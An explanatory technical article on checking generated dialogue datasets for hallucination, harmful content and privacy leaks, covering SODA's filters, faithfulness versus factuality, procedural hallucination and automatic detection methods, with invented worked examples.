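# Safety checks on generated dialogue datasets: hallucination, harmful content and privacy before release

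## How dialogue datasets are generated and checked

A generated dialogue dataset is a collection of conversations written wholly or mostly by a language model. These datasets range from a few hundred dialogues to more than a million, and researchers and companies use them to train and test AI systems. The generator (the model that writes the dialogues) can produce false statements and abusive or dangerous text, and it can repeat details about real people. Dataset makers therefore often screen the dialogues before release, using automatic filters, human readers or both.

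### Why people generate dialogues

Most everyday conversation goes unrecorded, and privacy concerns and the law restrict research on what people do record, such as text messages. *SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason for generating about 1.5 million social dialogues with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Earlier researchers had paid crowdworkers to chat on set themes, which kept their datasets small. PersonaChat has about 11,000 dialogues and EmpatheticDialogues about 25,000. Each SODA dialogue cost about two cents to generate. *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (Stolte and Fetzer, 2026) puts the cost of generating a German medical consultation of about 40 turns (a turn is one speaker's contribution) at less than one cent.

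In sensitive fields, access to real dialogues is a bigger obstacle than money. Stolte and Fetzer's consultations concern HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, for which real consultations are hard to obtain. Financial firms face a similar problem with customer calls. Zhang, Gao and Shiao (2026) point out in *DiRAFT* that masking names and account numbers is not enough, because non-public financial facts can remain in the text. Ethics, privacy and law also restrict access to real conversations between abusers and victims, so *ConVAWG* (2026) offers invented dialogues about violence against women and girls. That dataset is meant to contain harmful content, and a filter that removed every threat would make it useless.

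Different groups use generated dialogues for different purposes. *TurnWise* (2026) describes a way to turn single prompts into longer training conversations. In *From Tools to Teammates*, Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues (2025) generated 360 conversation histories between a mentor and a new employee to test whether models still follow a coding instruction many sessions after receiving it. *DialogPII* (2026) supplies invented transcripts in 11 languages for building detectors of personal information, which could make real conversations easier to share. The effect of an error depends on how the data is used. A false statement in training data may teach a model something untrue, while the same statement in a test may cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

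### Four ways of making a dataset

Many generators start from an invented scenario. Stolte and Fetzer had one model fill in a fictional patient record, checked the record against a fixed form, and then had a second model write a consultation to match. They describe the method as very beneficial for privacy because it uses no real patient's data. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) goes further and argues that makers of fully synthetic therapy dialogues can distribute test sets without the constraints of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, or ethics board review. Both arguments consider only the data the makers put in. The generator may have memorised parts of its training text, some of which is about real people, so the privacy question with invented scenarios is about that training text.

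Other makers start from seed data, meaning real documents or prompts, and expand it. *EMSDialog* (2026) turns the reports that ambulance crews write about patients into emergency conversations with several speakers. TurnWise starts from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with an AI assistant. GPT-4.1 writes additional user turns, and the real prompt becomes the last user turn of the new conversation, so a real user's words reappear by design. Makers who use seed data need to know what it contains and how much of it reappears in the generated dialogues.

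Rewriting keeps even more of the original, because the source is already a conversation. *LLMberjack* (2026) helps users turn branching debates from Reddit and Kialo, a debating site, into linear conversations among several speakers. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) rewords user messages in the style of invented personas and generates new replies. Of its 1.24 million conversations, 58% began as real WildChat logs. WildChat's makers had removed names, telephone numbers and similar details with automatic tools, but Doan and colleagues acknowledge that whatever remained can carry over into the rewrite. Their method makes this more likely because, to protect the meaning of each request, the software sets aside numbers, web addresses and quoted text before rewording and puts them back afterwards. A telephone number that WildChat's tools had missed would therefore reappear unchanged.

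The remaining method is to fine-tune a model (train it further) on private conversations and then sample new ones from it. The private text does not appear in any prompt, but it changes the model's parameters, and *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that text sampled from such a model can leak significant information about the fine-tuning data. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which generates tutoring and emotional-support conversations from a model trained on real ones, warns that this "does not by itself guarantee privacy". Near-copies of real dialogues were no more common in its output than in real data held out from training. This is reassuring about copying, but it does not show whether someone could work out whose conversations the model was trained on.

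The instruction given to the generator also affects how well the output protects private details. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) planted invented drug names in some artificial medical records and measured how readily models trained on different versions of the records revealed them. Privacy-aware rewriting, which included an instruction to replace rare details, protected the planted names better than plain paraphrasing did. In the paper's printed example, the paraphrase still contains the patient's name, date of birth and home address. A dataset maker could call either version "synthetic". The study used medical records, not dialogues.

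### Three checks and their errors

A hallucination check screens for invented content, such as a statement that conflicts with a source document, an earlier turn or real-world facts. A harmful-content check sorts text by categories such as violence or hate, often with a guard model trained for the purpose. A privacy check screens for details that could identify a real person and for signs that the generator copied its sources. Text that passes one check may still fail another. For example, a polite sentence that correctly gives a private citizen's home address would pass the first two checks, but it is a privacy problem because the address is accurate.

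Some faults appear only across a whole dataset. When Doan and colleagues first generated personas, the most common occupations for Switzerland were watchmaker and software engineer. Thousands of Swiss watchmakers amount to a stereotype even if each persona is unobjectionable by itself, so the team chose occupations independently of region. In a large dataset, even a low error rate leaves many errors. SODA has more than 11 million turns, so if one in 2,000 were abusive, it would contain over 5,000 abusive turns.

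A check can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is an acceptable dialogue that the check flags, and a false negative is a bad one that it passes. Two ratios describe how often this happens:

- Precision is the share of flagged dialogues that really are bad: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
- Recall is the share of bad dialogues that the check flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).

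Suppose that 100 dialogues out of 10,000 are bad, and that a filter flags 180, of which 80 are bad. Its precision is 80/180, or 44%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. The release then includes 20 bad dialogues and loses 100 good ones. The filter's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that are right, is 98.8%. A filter that flagged nothing would score 99%, so accuracy is a poor guide when bad dialogues are rare.

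Many filters score each dialogue, and the dataset's makers discard any that score above a threshold they choose. Lowering the threshold catches more bad dialogues but usually discards more good ones too.

### SODA, filter by filter

SODA remains a useful case because its makers published what nearly every filter removed, though newer models have long since surpassed the one that generated it. Each dialogue began as an entry in a commonsense knowledge graph, a database of everyday events with their likely causes and effects. One entry links "PersonX moves a step closer to the goal" with "to take the first step". A template turned the entry into plain sentences and replaced PersonX with a common first name. GPT-3.5 expanded these sentences into a story of two or three sentences, supplied a second speaker where the entry had only one (here, a coach), and wrote the conversation.

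Kim and colleagues started with 2.2 million such conversations and applied these filters in order:

| Filter | What it removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Repetition, missing speaker labels and similar faults | 6.3% |
| Length | Fewer than 4 turns or more than 20 | 5.7% |
| Number of speakers | More than two speakers | 11.3% |
| Type of speaker | A speaker that is not human, such as a dog or a broomstick | 5.6% |
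| Canary | Situations needing human intervention | 4.3% |
| Rewire API | A score above 0.5 for violence, hate or sexually explicit content | about 1% |
| GPT-3.5 relevance check | Dialogues that lack the event they started from | about 5% |

After filtering, 1,486,896 conversations remained, or 68.9% of the original set. The published filtering rates do not quite match that figure. About 61% should remain if every percentage refers to the original set and no conversation failed twice, or about 67% if each percentage refers to the conversations left after the previous filter. The paper does not specify which base it uses. In either case, most of the discarded conversations were removed for garbled text, wrong length or wrong speakers, and the two safety filters account for only about 5 percentage points.

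The share of conversations that survives filtering is a poor measure of quality, because a high removal rate can mean a strict filter or a weak generator. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports a drop from 214,528 generated conversations to 105,128 after filtering and the removal of some tied comparisons. Doan and colleagues went from 1,606,837 conversations to 1,237,976 at their last check, which covers six faults, including truncation, incoherence and invented personal experience. Conversations with replies from one of their two generators passed this check 89.2% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the other.

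*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Canary, the first of SODA's two safety filters. It is unrelated to the "canaries" of privacy research, which are artificial records planted to detect leaks. Canary gives each dialogue one of three broad labels: casual, needs caution (for talk that is rude, biased, toxic or unethical), or needs intervention (for medical emergencies, imminent danger and other cases where a person should step in). The best version reached 77.1% accuracy on test dialogues from its own dataset, and its makers acknowledge that it sometimes flags casual talk.

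SODA's filtering removed conversations that Canary marked as needing intervention, along with any that the Rewire API, a commercial web service, scored above 0.5 for toxicity in any one of the three categories. Biased or cruel exchanges that Canary marked "needs caution" stayed in unless Rewire caught them. The SODA paper gives no precision or recall for either filter on SODA's own dialogues, though it acknowledges that no safety model or toxicity detector catches everything.

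The relevance check, however, was tested against human judgment. GPT-3.5 and human judges each answered "yes", "no" or "unknown" to whether the starting event occurred in the story and conversation, for 100 examples. On "yes" answers, GPT-3.5 had a precision and a recall of 96.9%. These figures treat good dialogues as the thing to find, the reverse of the convention above, and they make the check look much better than it was. Together with the overall score of 94%, they imply that the judges accepted 97 of the 100 examples, and that GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected three of those and accepted all three that the judges had not. Accepting everything would therefore have worked better on this sample. Three bad examples are too few to show that the check doesn't work, since a check that catches half of all bad dialogues would miss three in a row one time in eight. But the 96.9% figures are no evidence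 that it can find a bad dialogue. GPT-3.5 was also judging dialogues it had written itself, whereas Doan and colleagues chose a judge model that had written none of their data, to avoid a bias towards its own output.

In *Soda-Eval*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) later audited SODA for remaining faults. They first read 100 dialogues by hand, saw no antisocial content and, knowing that SODA had been filtered for safety, left that category off their list of faults. They then had GPT-4 grade 122,648 responses from 10,000 dialogues. GPT-4 found no fault in 74.6% of the responses. It reported lapses in coherence, such as a speaker contradicting an earlier turn, in 6.9%, and antisocial content, which the manual reading had not found, in fewer than 0.5%. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's findings 86% of the time on average, so some of them may be wrong.

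Nobody checked SODA for factual accuracy before its release. The relevance check compared each dialogue with its starting event, so a dialogue could pass with a wrong date or medical fact. Crowdworkers compared SODA with two older datasets on qualities such as flow, consistency and specificity, but not accuracy. This omission matters less for small talk than it would for medical advice, and SODA's makers say it lacks conversations grounded in science or history.

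They did not test for leaks of personal information either. Their paper lists private information among the harmful things that a large language model might reveal, but the precautions it describes deal with bias and toxicity. As one of these precautions, the team replaced all the names in the filtered conversations with random ones from the 10,000 most common in US Social Security records. The aim was to represent more genders and ethnic backgrounds, because models tend to associate certain names with certain traits. The team did not change the pronouns, and GPT-4 later flagged many of the resulting mismatches as errors. Replacing the names would also have removed a real person's name if GPT-3.5 had reproduced one, but not an employer, street address or telephone number in the same dialogue.

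## What counts as a hallucination in a generated dialogue

A hallucination check, like SODA's relevance check, can only find conflicts with the reference it uses. That reference might be a source document, a speaker's profile, the earlier turns, a procedure a speaker should follow, or facts about the world.

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a dataset maker wants to generate a phone call between Rosa and the receptionist of a travel clinic. The generator receives Rosa's profile (she is a teacher and a vegetarian), an old clinic leaflet, and an instruction that the receptionist must ask for a date of birth before booking an appointment. According to the leaflet, the clinic closes at weekends and a yellow fever vaccination certificate lasts ten years. The ten-year limit was the international rule until 2016, when certificates became valid for life.

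In the generated call, Rosa mentions her dog and says she is travelling to Brazil alone. The receptionist tells her that mosquitoes spread yellow fever and that her certificate will last ten years, then books her in for Saturday without asking for her date of birth. Rosa asks whether her husband, who is flying with her, needs the vaccine too.

| In the dialogue | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa has a dog | Profile, if only contradictions count | Profile, if every detail needs support |
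| Mosquitoes spread yellow fever | Facts of the world | Leaflet, if every detail needs support |
| The certificate lasts ten years | Leaflet | Facts of the world |
| The appointment is on a Saturday | Profile | Leaflet |
| Rosa's husband is flying with her | Profile | Earlier turns |
| The receptionist never asks for a date of birth | Facts of the world | Procedure |

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source, and factuality is agreement with the facts of the world. The claim about the ten-year certificate is faithful but false, while the remark about mosquitoes is true but unsupported by the leaflet. A dataset maker who uses a source must also decide whether to reject only statements that contradict it or also those that go beyond it. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of conversations with assistants that use software tools, has separate labels for these two faults.

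Checking a dialogue against its own earlier turns requires no outside source. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), which generates conversations with heart patients, counts it as a fault if a symptom changes between turns 3 and 5. A language model rewrites only the flagged utterance, and the software keeps the new version only if it scores better. This makes the patient consistent but doesn't ensure that the illness is plausible.

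### Faithfulness to a profile

Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, give a formal definition of faithfulness to a profile. Their dataset, Synthetic-Persona-Chat, contains 20,000 generated conversations and grew out of the crowdworkers' PersonaChat. Each speaker has a profile made up of attributes, which are short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian". A dialogue D is faithful if, for every attribute in either profile,

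P(attribute | D) ≥ P(attribute)

The probabilities come from an inference model, which estimates how likely an attribute is to be true of a speaker. A dialogue is unfaithful if reading it lowers the model's estimate for any attribute. Suppose the model puts the chance that a speaker is vegetarian at 5% before it reads the dialogue. If the speaker praises a steak and the estimate falls to 1%, the dialogue is unfaithful. A conversation about trains that leaves the estimate at 5% passes.

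The formula would also pass a dialogue that gave Rosa a dog, three children or a criminal record, because her profile has nothing to do with any of them. A dialogue in which a speaker has two brothers in one turn and no siblings in another also passes, unless the profile mentions siblings. But the formula is very strict about the attributes it does cover, so a dialogue fails if a vegetarian enjoys a barbecue and the estimate slips from 5% to 4.9%. A dialogue containing only greetings would satisfy the formula, but the paper separately requires that a reader can infer at least one attribute of each speaker.

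The filter that Jandaghi and colleagues built does not calculate these probabilities. It is part of a loop between a generator and a critic, both of which are the same language model with different prompts. The generator receives five sample conversations with their profiles and writes several candidates for a new pair of speakers. The critic consists of several "experts", each a separate prompt:

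- The faithfulness expert looks for contradictions between the conversation and either profile, guided by a few examples that people selected.
- The toxicity expert looks for harmful traits such as bias and hate.
- The quality experts compare the remaining candidates on points such as depth and coherence, and a majority vote picks the best one.

The team ran three rounds and added the winning conversations from each round to the pool of samples for the next. Any fault the critic misses can therefore become an example for later dialogues. Jandaghi and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model to both generate and critique the dialogues limits the quality of the dataset.

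The examples in the faithfulness prompt show how lenient the filter is. In one example labelled "faithful", a speaker mentions a dog and a cat that are not in the profile and claims to be a librarian, although the profile describes someone who is applying for publishing jobs and whose mother is a librarian. The librarian claim arguably fails the formula, since a working librarian is less likely to be looking for a job in publishing. In another "faithful" example, one speaker claims the other's twin brother, short stature and tap-dancing prizes. The explanation given in the prompt is that both speakers could be short. A filter that follows these examples will let through dialogues in which the generator has mixed up the two people.

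The paper reports faithfulness scores between 76.6% and 80.5%. Annotators read a conversation and chose which of eight attributes, four real and four decoys, they could infer about a speaker. The score is the share of their choices that were real, not the share of dialogues that were faithful. An invented detail, such as a pet dog, does not lower the score unless it happens to match one of the decoys.

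The faithfulness expert improved the data. Without it, the score fell from 78.5% to 66.1%, and annotators recognised 23.1% of the real attributes instead of 36.4%. The difference was smaller when GPT-3.5 checked for attributes that the conversations strongly contradicted, with a contradiction rate of 28.8% without the expert and 24.5% with it. Either the expert missed many contradictions or GPT-3.5 reported too many.

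### Faithfulness to a document

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) used a much stricter definition to audit human-written dialogues. Its main dataset was Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one crowdworker, the "wizard", sees a short Wikipedia passage at each turn while discussing a topic with another. The audit counted a response as a hallucination if the passage did not fully support it, even if it was true.

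Two linguists labelled 200 responses and found hallucination in 62% of them. Of all 200 responses, 19.7% had no support in the passage and 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported material. Crowdworkers then labelled 4,000 responses and found hallucination in 74.4%. Agreement was high in both groups, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for the linguists and 0.75 for the crowdworkers, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

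These figures count opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinations, so they are not rates of falsehood. Such disclosures made up about half of the hallucinations in the linguists' sample. In one example, the passage is about time-travel stories and the wizard names a Harry Potter book as a favourite. The passage cannot support that, but few people would call it an error. The passages averaged only 27 words, so a wizard who kept strictly to them would have had little to talk about. The high kappa values show that annotators could apply the definition consistently, but not that it picks out the faults a dataset maker cares about.

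Dziri and colleagues also trained three models on the dialogues and had the linguists label 200 responses from each. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, hallucinated in 81.2% of its responses, well above the 62% in the human-written sample. Its rate was also higher than the human-written rate on two other datasets, with 81.5% against 66.5% on CMU-DoG and 79.0% against 63.9% on TopicalChat. The paper calls this amplification. The evidence is weaker for the second model, DoHA, which hallucinated in 68.5% of its responses on Wizard of Wikipedia. With samples of this size, chance could explain the difference from 62%.

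The third model, CTRL, was trained with extra signals that steered it towards the passage, and its hallucination rate on Wizard of Wikipedia was only 36%. But 42% of its responses were "uncooperative", mostly meaning that they copied the passage with little regard for the conversation. A dataset maker who selects dialogues for faithfulness alone could end up with many such responses.

Newer audits of generated dialogues often use narrower definitions of hallucination. *ToolWeave* (2026) generates conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, for example to make a payment, so the sources to check against include the list of available tools and the user's own words. The paper examined 200 dialogues from each of three generated datasets and found no hallucination in 80% of its own dialogues, 46.5% of ToolDial's and 16.5% of those in its reconstruction of ToolFlow. In ToolDial, 30.5%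 of dialogues contained an invented tool name, while the only hallucinations in ToolWeave were wrong values. In one case, a user asks to pay $201.40 and the assistant enters 20140. That would be correct if the tool counts in cents but a hundredfold overcharge if it counts in dollars, so a checker needs the tool's specification as well as the conversation.

### Faithfulness against factuality

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured what happens when a check uses one definition and its users want the other. They collected 900 answers that three small language models gave to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. Their two definitions are:

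- Under faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support.
- Under factual correctness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific, verifiable claim that is false.

Suppose the question is "What colour is a clear sky?" and the reference answer is "blue". The answer "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean" fails the faithfulness test but passes the factual one. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", "Lyon" fails both tests. "Paris, founded in 1887" also fails both, because the date is false even though the city is correct.

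A human annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking facts up where the reference was not enough, and judged 401 of them to be hallucinations and 499 acceptable. A second annotator labelled 300 of them and agreed on 90%. The researchers then gave LLM judges (language models prompted to grade the answers) a prompt based on one definition or the other. They also tested a natural language inference (NLI) model, which decides whether one text follows from another. Adding up the published results for all three sets of answers gives these totals:

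| Checker | Definition applied | Acceptable answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Factual correctness | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | 216 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B | Factual correctness | 26 | 260 |
| NLI model | Faithfulness | 468 | 6 |

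With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three-quarters of the acceptable answers and missed almost no hallucinations. The factual prompt removed most of these false positives, but GPT-5.4 then missed more hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed much less, apparently because it already tended to accept true additions under the faithfulness prompt. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, flagged too many answers with the faithfulness prompt and missed most of the hallucinations with the factual one, so a suitable definition is not enough to make a weak model a reliable judge.

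Wording and length do not explain the difference. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, a short factual prompt worked almost as well as a long one with step-by-step rules, but adding such rules to the faithfulness prompt reduced agreement with the annotator. When the researchers removed the extra material from some answers, the false-positive rate under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

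The table uses the factual standard to define errors, so a team that wanted every statement to come from its source might regard many of the 381 flags as correct. The study also used single questions and answers, not conversations. Dialogue usually contains more opinions, small talk and personal detail, so a faithfulness prompt would probably flag even more harmless material.

### Faithfulness to a procedure

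Rosa's receptionist failed to ask for a date of birth, which is an omission rather than a false statement. *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of fault procedural hallucination, in which each turn is fluent and plausible but the conversation departs from the process the speaker should follow. The paper describes a process by its stages, the actions open to the agent, the rule for moving from one stage to the next, and the goal. Its four types of fault affect different parts of this description. In the paper's example, a caller named Mark wants to view an apartment, and the agent should ask which one.

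- Under the wrong workflow, the agent starts an apartment search and asks about his budget.
- Under the wrong choice of step, it announces that the viewing is booked before it knows which apartment he wants.
- Under the wrong goal, it tries to interest him in co-living.
- Under a conflicting constraint, it keeps to the workflow but asks him to confirm his name, which he has just given.

Burdisso and colleagues built the DialFork dataset from the workflows and role instructions for 24 tasks in STAR, an older dataset in which people played both sides of each conversation. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, played both parts and produced 2,134 dialogues that followed the workflow. The researchers then reran each dialogue with the same random seed, so that it began the same way apart from occasional small changes of wording, and inserted an instruction at one of four points that made the agent deviate.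 Four types of fault at four points gave 16 altered versions of each dialogue, for a total of 36,278 dialogues including the originals. The method records where each fault begins, which is hard to establish in ordinary data.

Thirty volunteers judged 428 of the conversations. They rated how well each one followed the expected process before learning how it had been made. Unaltered dialogues averaged 94 out of 100. Among the three types that break the workflow, dialogues altered at the last of the four points averaged 58, and those altered from the agent's first turn averaged 14. The volunteers then read the inserted instruction and confirmed that the agent had followed it in 91% of altered dialogues. When they were given a false instruction for an unaltered dialogue, in 8% of cases they said the agent had followed it.

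Automatic detection was harder, particularly without the reference workflow. Five language models that read whole dialogues without seeing the workflow flagged 72% to 83% of the altered dialogues and 10% to 30% of the unaltered ones. Given the workflow, they flagged at least 93% of the altered dialogues, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 17% to 82%. The highest rate was GPT-OSS-20B's, up from 20% without the workflow. Simpler detectors, which had learned the usual order of steps from unaltered dialogues, flagged 93% to 95% of the altered dialogues, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 16%.

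Even a 12% false-positive rate is high when most dialogues are sound. If one dialogue in 100 deviated, a detector with that rate that caught 93% of the faults would flag about 13 good dialogues for every bad one. DialFork's faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones, because the agent was explicitly instructed to deviate. The conflicting constraints are a borderline case, since a dataset maker might reasonably keep a dialogue in which the agent checks a name twice, even though this is tiresome.

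### When invention matters

Much of a generated dialogue is invented by design, and most of the invention is harmless. A fictional speaker's hobby misleads nobody in small talk. But such a detail can matter if the dataset is used to train models to infer a speaker's profile from a conversation, as Jandaghi and colleagues suggest. If a speaker talks about her dog and her profile does not include one, a model that correctly infers the dog may be marked wrong.

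Some checks explicitly exempt harmless material. *TEA-Bench* (2026), which tests emotional-support assistants, identifies facts or advice that depend on the user's situation, then compares them with what the user has already revealed and any tool results. It skips general coping suggestions and expressions of sympathy. An assistant can therefore suggest a walk, but recommending a particular park near the user's home counts as a hallucination unless that park appeared in the conversation or a search result.

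Medical dialogues often contain both invented small talk and invented medical details. *MedSynth* (2025) turns medical notes into conversations between doctors and patients. One of its two agents adds small talk to make the conversations more realistic and checks that all the information in the note appears accurately in the dialogue. This check should catch a missing allergy, but a dialogue that adds a drug not in the note could still pass, because nothing from the note is missing.

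An invented dose is dangerous because it can look normal. A check against medical knowledge may miss it if the source gives no dose and the doctor in the dialogue recommends a common one. A faithfulness check will pass a tenfold dosing error if the doctor repeats it from the source. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) requires each relevant claim to have support in the input, which rules out invented doses, and to be medically sound, which rules out impossible dose ranges.

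What counts as a hallucination also depends on who is speaking. Real patients misremember their doses, so a generated patient who does the same may be realistic, and a dataset for training doctors to notice such mistakes would need examples of them. The dialogue becomes a problem when the doctor accepts the wrong dose. A check that applies the same standard to both speakers would either flag the patient's mistake along with the doctor's or miss both.

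Requiring the source to directly support every statement can be too strict for what doctors say, because doctors draw conclusions that the patient has not stated. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that strict grounding rules ignore this and that medical inference is different from fabrication. If a patient describes chest pain that comes on with exercise and goes away with rest, a doctor may reasonably suspect angina although nobody has used the word. Allowing such inferences removes a source of false positives, but the person or model doing the checking then needs enough medical knowledge to tell a sound inference from a wrong one.

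## How automatic hallucination checks work and what they miss

Automatic hallucination checks compare a dialogue with the source given to the generator, other samples from the same model, a judge model's own knowledge, or web pages. The cost of running these checks on a large dataset varies widely.

### Comparing a turn with a source

An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It gives three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it leaves it open. In a hallucination check, the premise is the source and the hypothesis is a turn from the dialogue. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, use the score

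s = 1 − P(entailment)

and flag any response whose score is above a threshold.

Suppose the premise is the travel clinic's leaflet, which says that the clinic closes at weekends, and the receptionist tells Rosa that it is open on Saturday. The model might give probabilities of 2% for entailment, 90% for contradiction and 8% for neither, so s is 0.98. The leaflet does not mention the remark that mosquitoes spread yellow fever, so the probabilities for it might be 5%, 2% and 93%, which makes s 0.95. The check would flag both statements. A dataset maker who wants to reject only contradictions can use the contradiction probability instead.

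Faujdar and Kadvani tested NLI and some simpler methods on the dialogue part of HaluEval, a benchmark in which each response comes with a passage of background knowledge and the conversation so far. About half of the responses contain a plausible error that ChatGPT wrote on request. The researchers set each method's threshold on 1,000 examples and tested it on another 2,000, using an ordinary laptop.

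| Method | What it measures | AUC | Precision | Recall | Responses per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Longest sequence of words shared with the source | 0.612 | 57.7% | 64.0% | about 900 |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in overall meaning | 0.656 | 63.6% | 47.5% | about 58 |
| BERTScore | Word-by-word closeness in meaning | 0.637 | 57.2% | 72.2% | about 62 |
| NLI | Lack of entailment | 0.713 | 60.0% | 78.1% | about 3.9 |
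| Combination | 0.9 × NLI + 0.1 × semantic similarity | 0.749 | 64.0% | 75.6% | about 3.7 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound response. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best method, the combination, classified only 67% of the responses correctly. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 41% of the sound responses and missed 24% of the hallucinations. The errors that NLI missed included a wrong film director, which fit the conversation but conflicted with the background passage.

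The three overlap methods treated greater similarity to the source as a sign of hallucination. This worked because ChatGPT had made its errors plausible by keeping them close to the source. On naturally occurring errors, the same rule could discard the most faithful dialogues, so dataset makers should check on their own data whether a higher score indicates hallucination or faithfulness before using it.

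The NLI check also works poorly on long sources. It read only the first 800 characters of each source, roughly 130 words, while the documents in HaluEval's summarisation task had a median length of 3,458 characters. On that task its AUC was 0.567, barely above chance. Giving the model 1,600 characters raised this to 0.629, but at 3,200 characters it fell to 0.577 because the input was longer than the model was designed to handle. Splitting the source into chunks, comparing every summary sentence with every chunk, and averaging each sentence's best entailment score raised the AUC to 0.683, but needed about 20 times as many comparisons. Dataset makers who generate dialogues from long medical notes or reports would face the same trade-off. Even without the extra comparisons, checking SODA's 11 million turns at 3.9 a second would take about a month on one laptop.

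### Scoring claim by claim

A single score for a whole turn does not show which of its statements is wrong. Many checks therefore use a language model to split the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact, and verify the claims separately. The result is

claim score = supported claims ÷ all claims

and the hallucination rate is 1 minus this score.

Suppose the clinic's leaflet also includes a price of £70 and an instruction to have the vaccination at least ten days before travelling. In the first turn of a new call, the receptionist says that the vaccination costs £70 and that the clinic is open on Saturday. Rosa replies that she flies in three weeks and asks how late she can have the vaccination. In the third turn, the receptionist answers, "At least ten days before, but we can do it then, and it lasts ten years."

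| Turn | Claim, written out in full | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A yellow fever vaccination costs £70 | Supports it |
| 1 | The clinic is open on Saturday | Contradicts it |
| 2 | Rosa flies in three weeks | Does not mention it |
| 3 | Travellers need the vaccination at least ten days before leaving | Supports it |
| 3 | The clinic can vaccinate Rosa on Saturday | Contradicts it |
| 3 | The vaccination certificate lasts ten years | Supports it |

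The score is 3/6, or 50%. Excluding Rosa's travel plans, which no clinic leaflet could support, raises it to 3/5, or 60%. Also counting the two Saturday claims as one error raises it to 3/4, or 75%. All three methods are defensible, so a published claim score is hard to interpret without the counting rules.

A low error rate per claim can still mean a high error rate per dialogue. If 10% of claims are unsupported, each dialogue contains five claims, and errors occur independently, 41% of dialogues will contain at least one unsupported claim.

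### What dialogue adds

People leave out words that the other speaker can fill in. When the receptionist says "we can do it then, and it lasts ten years", the first "it" means the vaccination, the second means the certificate, and "then" means Saturday. An NLI model cannot resolve these references if its only input is this sentence and the leaflet.

One solution is to have a language model rewrite each claim in full, as in the table above. The model can make mistakes, for example by taking "then" to mean the day of the flight. Another solution is to add earlier turns to the premise, as Faujdar and Kadvani did with up to 200 characters of the conversation. But the earlier turns then count as evidence, so the receptionist's false statement about Saturday in turn 1 could appear to support the same statement in turn 3.

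A check that reads each turn separately could miss an error that appears only when several turns are combined. For example, a doctor might recommend 500 mg paracetamol tablets in one turn, say "two at a time" in the next, and later answer "every two hours" when the patient asks how often. Together these instructions add up to 12 g a day, three times the usual adult maximum.

Early errors can also recur. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which models had to cite a source for each factual claim. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer appeared again in later answers. Hallucination rates also tended to rise over the conversation in tasks that required citations, which Fan and colleagues attribute to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. On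 programming tasks the rate fell, apparently because the questions became narrower. A check for contradictions between turns will miss a repeated error because the turns agree with each other.

### Agreement across repeated samples

When no source is available, one option is SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which has the model answer the same prompt several times and measures how well the answers agree. The idea is that a model's answers tend to be consistent about facts it learned in training and to vary when it hallucinates.

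Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, uses a version based on claims. The model gives five answers, a program splits each into claims, and the agreement between any two answers is

agreement = claims in both answers ÷ distinct claims in either answer

Suppose one answer gives the vaccination's price as £70, the certificate's validity as ten years, and the clinic as closed on Saturday. A second answer is the same except that it gives the clinic as open on Saturday. The two answers share two of four distinct claims, so their agreement is 0.5. Five answers make ten pairs to compare, and generating five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one.

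Semantic entropy is a related measure that groups answers by meaning. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is

SE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

If seven of ten answers say the clinic is closed on Saturday and three say it is open, the entropy (using natural logarithms) is 0.61. If all ten wrongly say it is open, the entropy is zero, the same as if all ten were correct.

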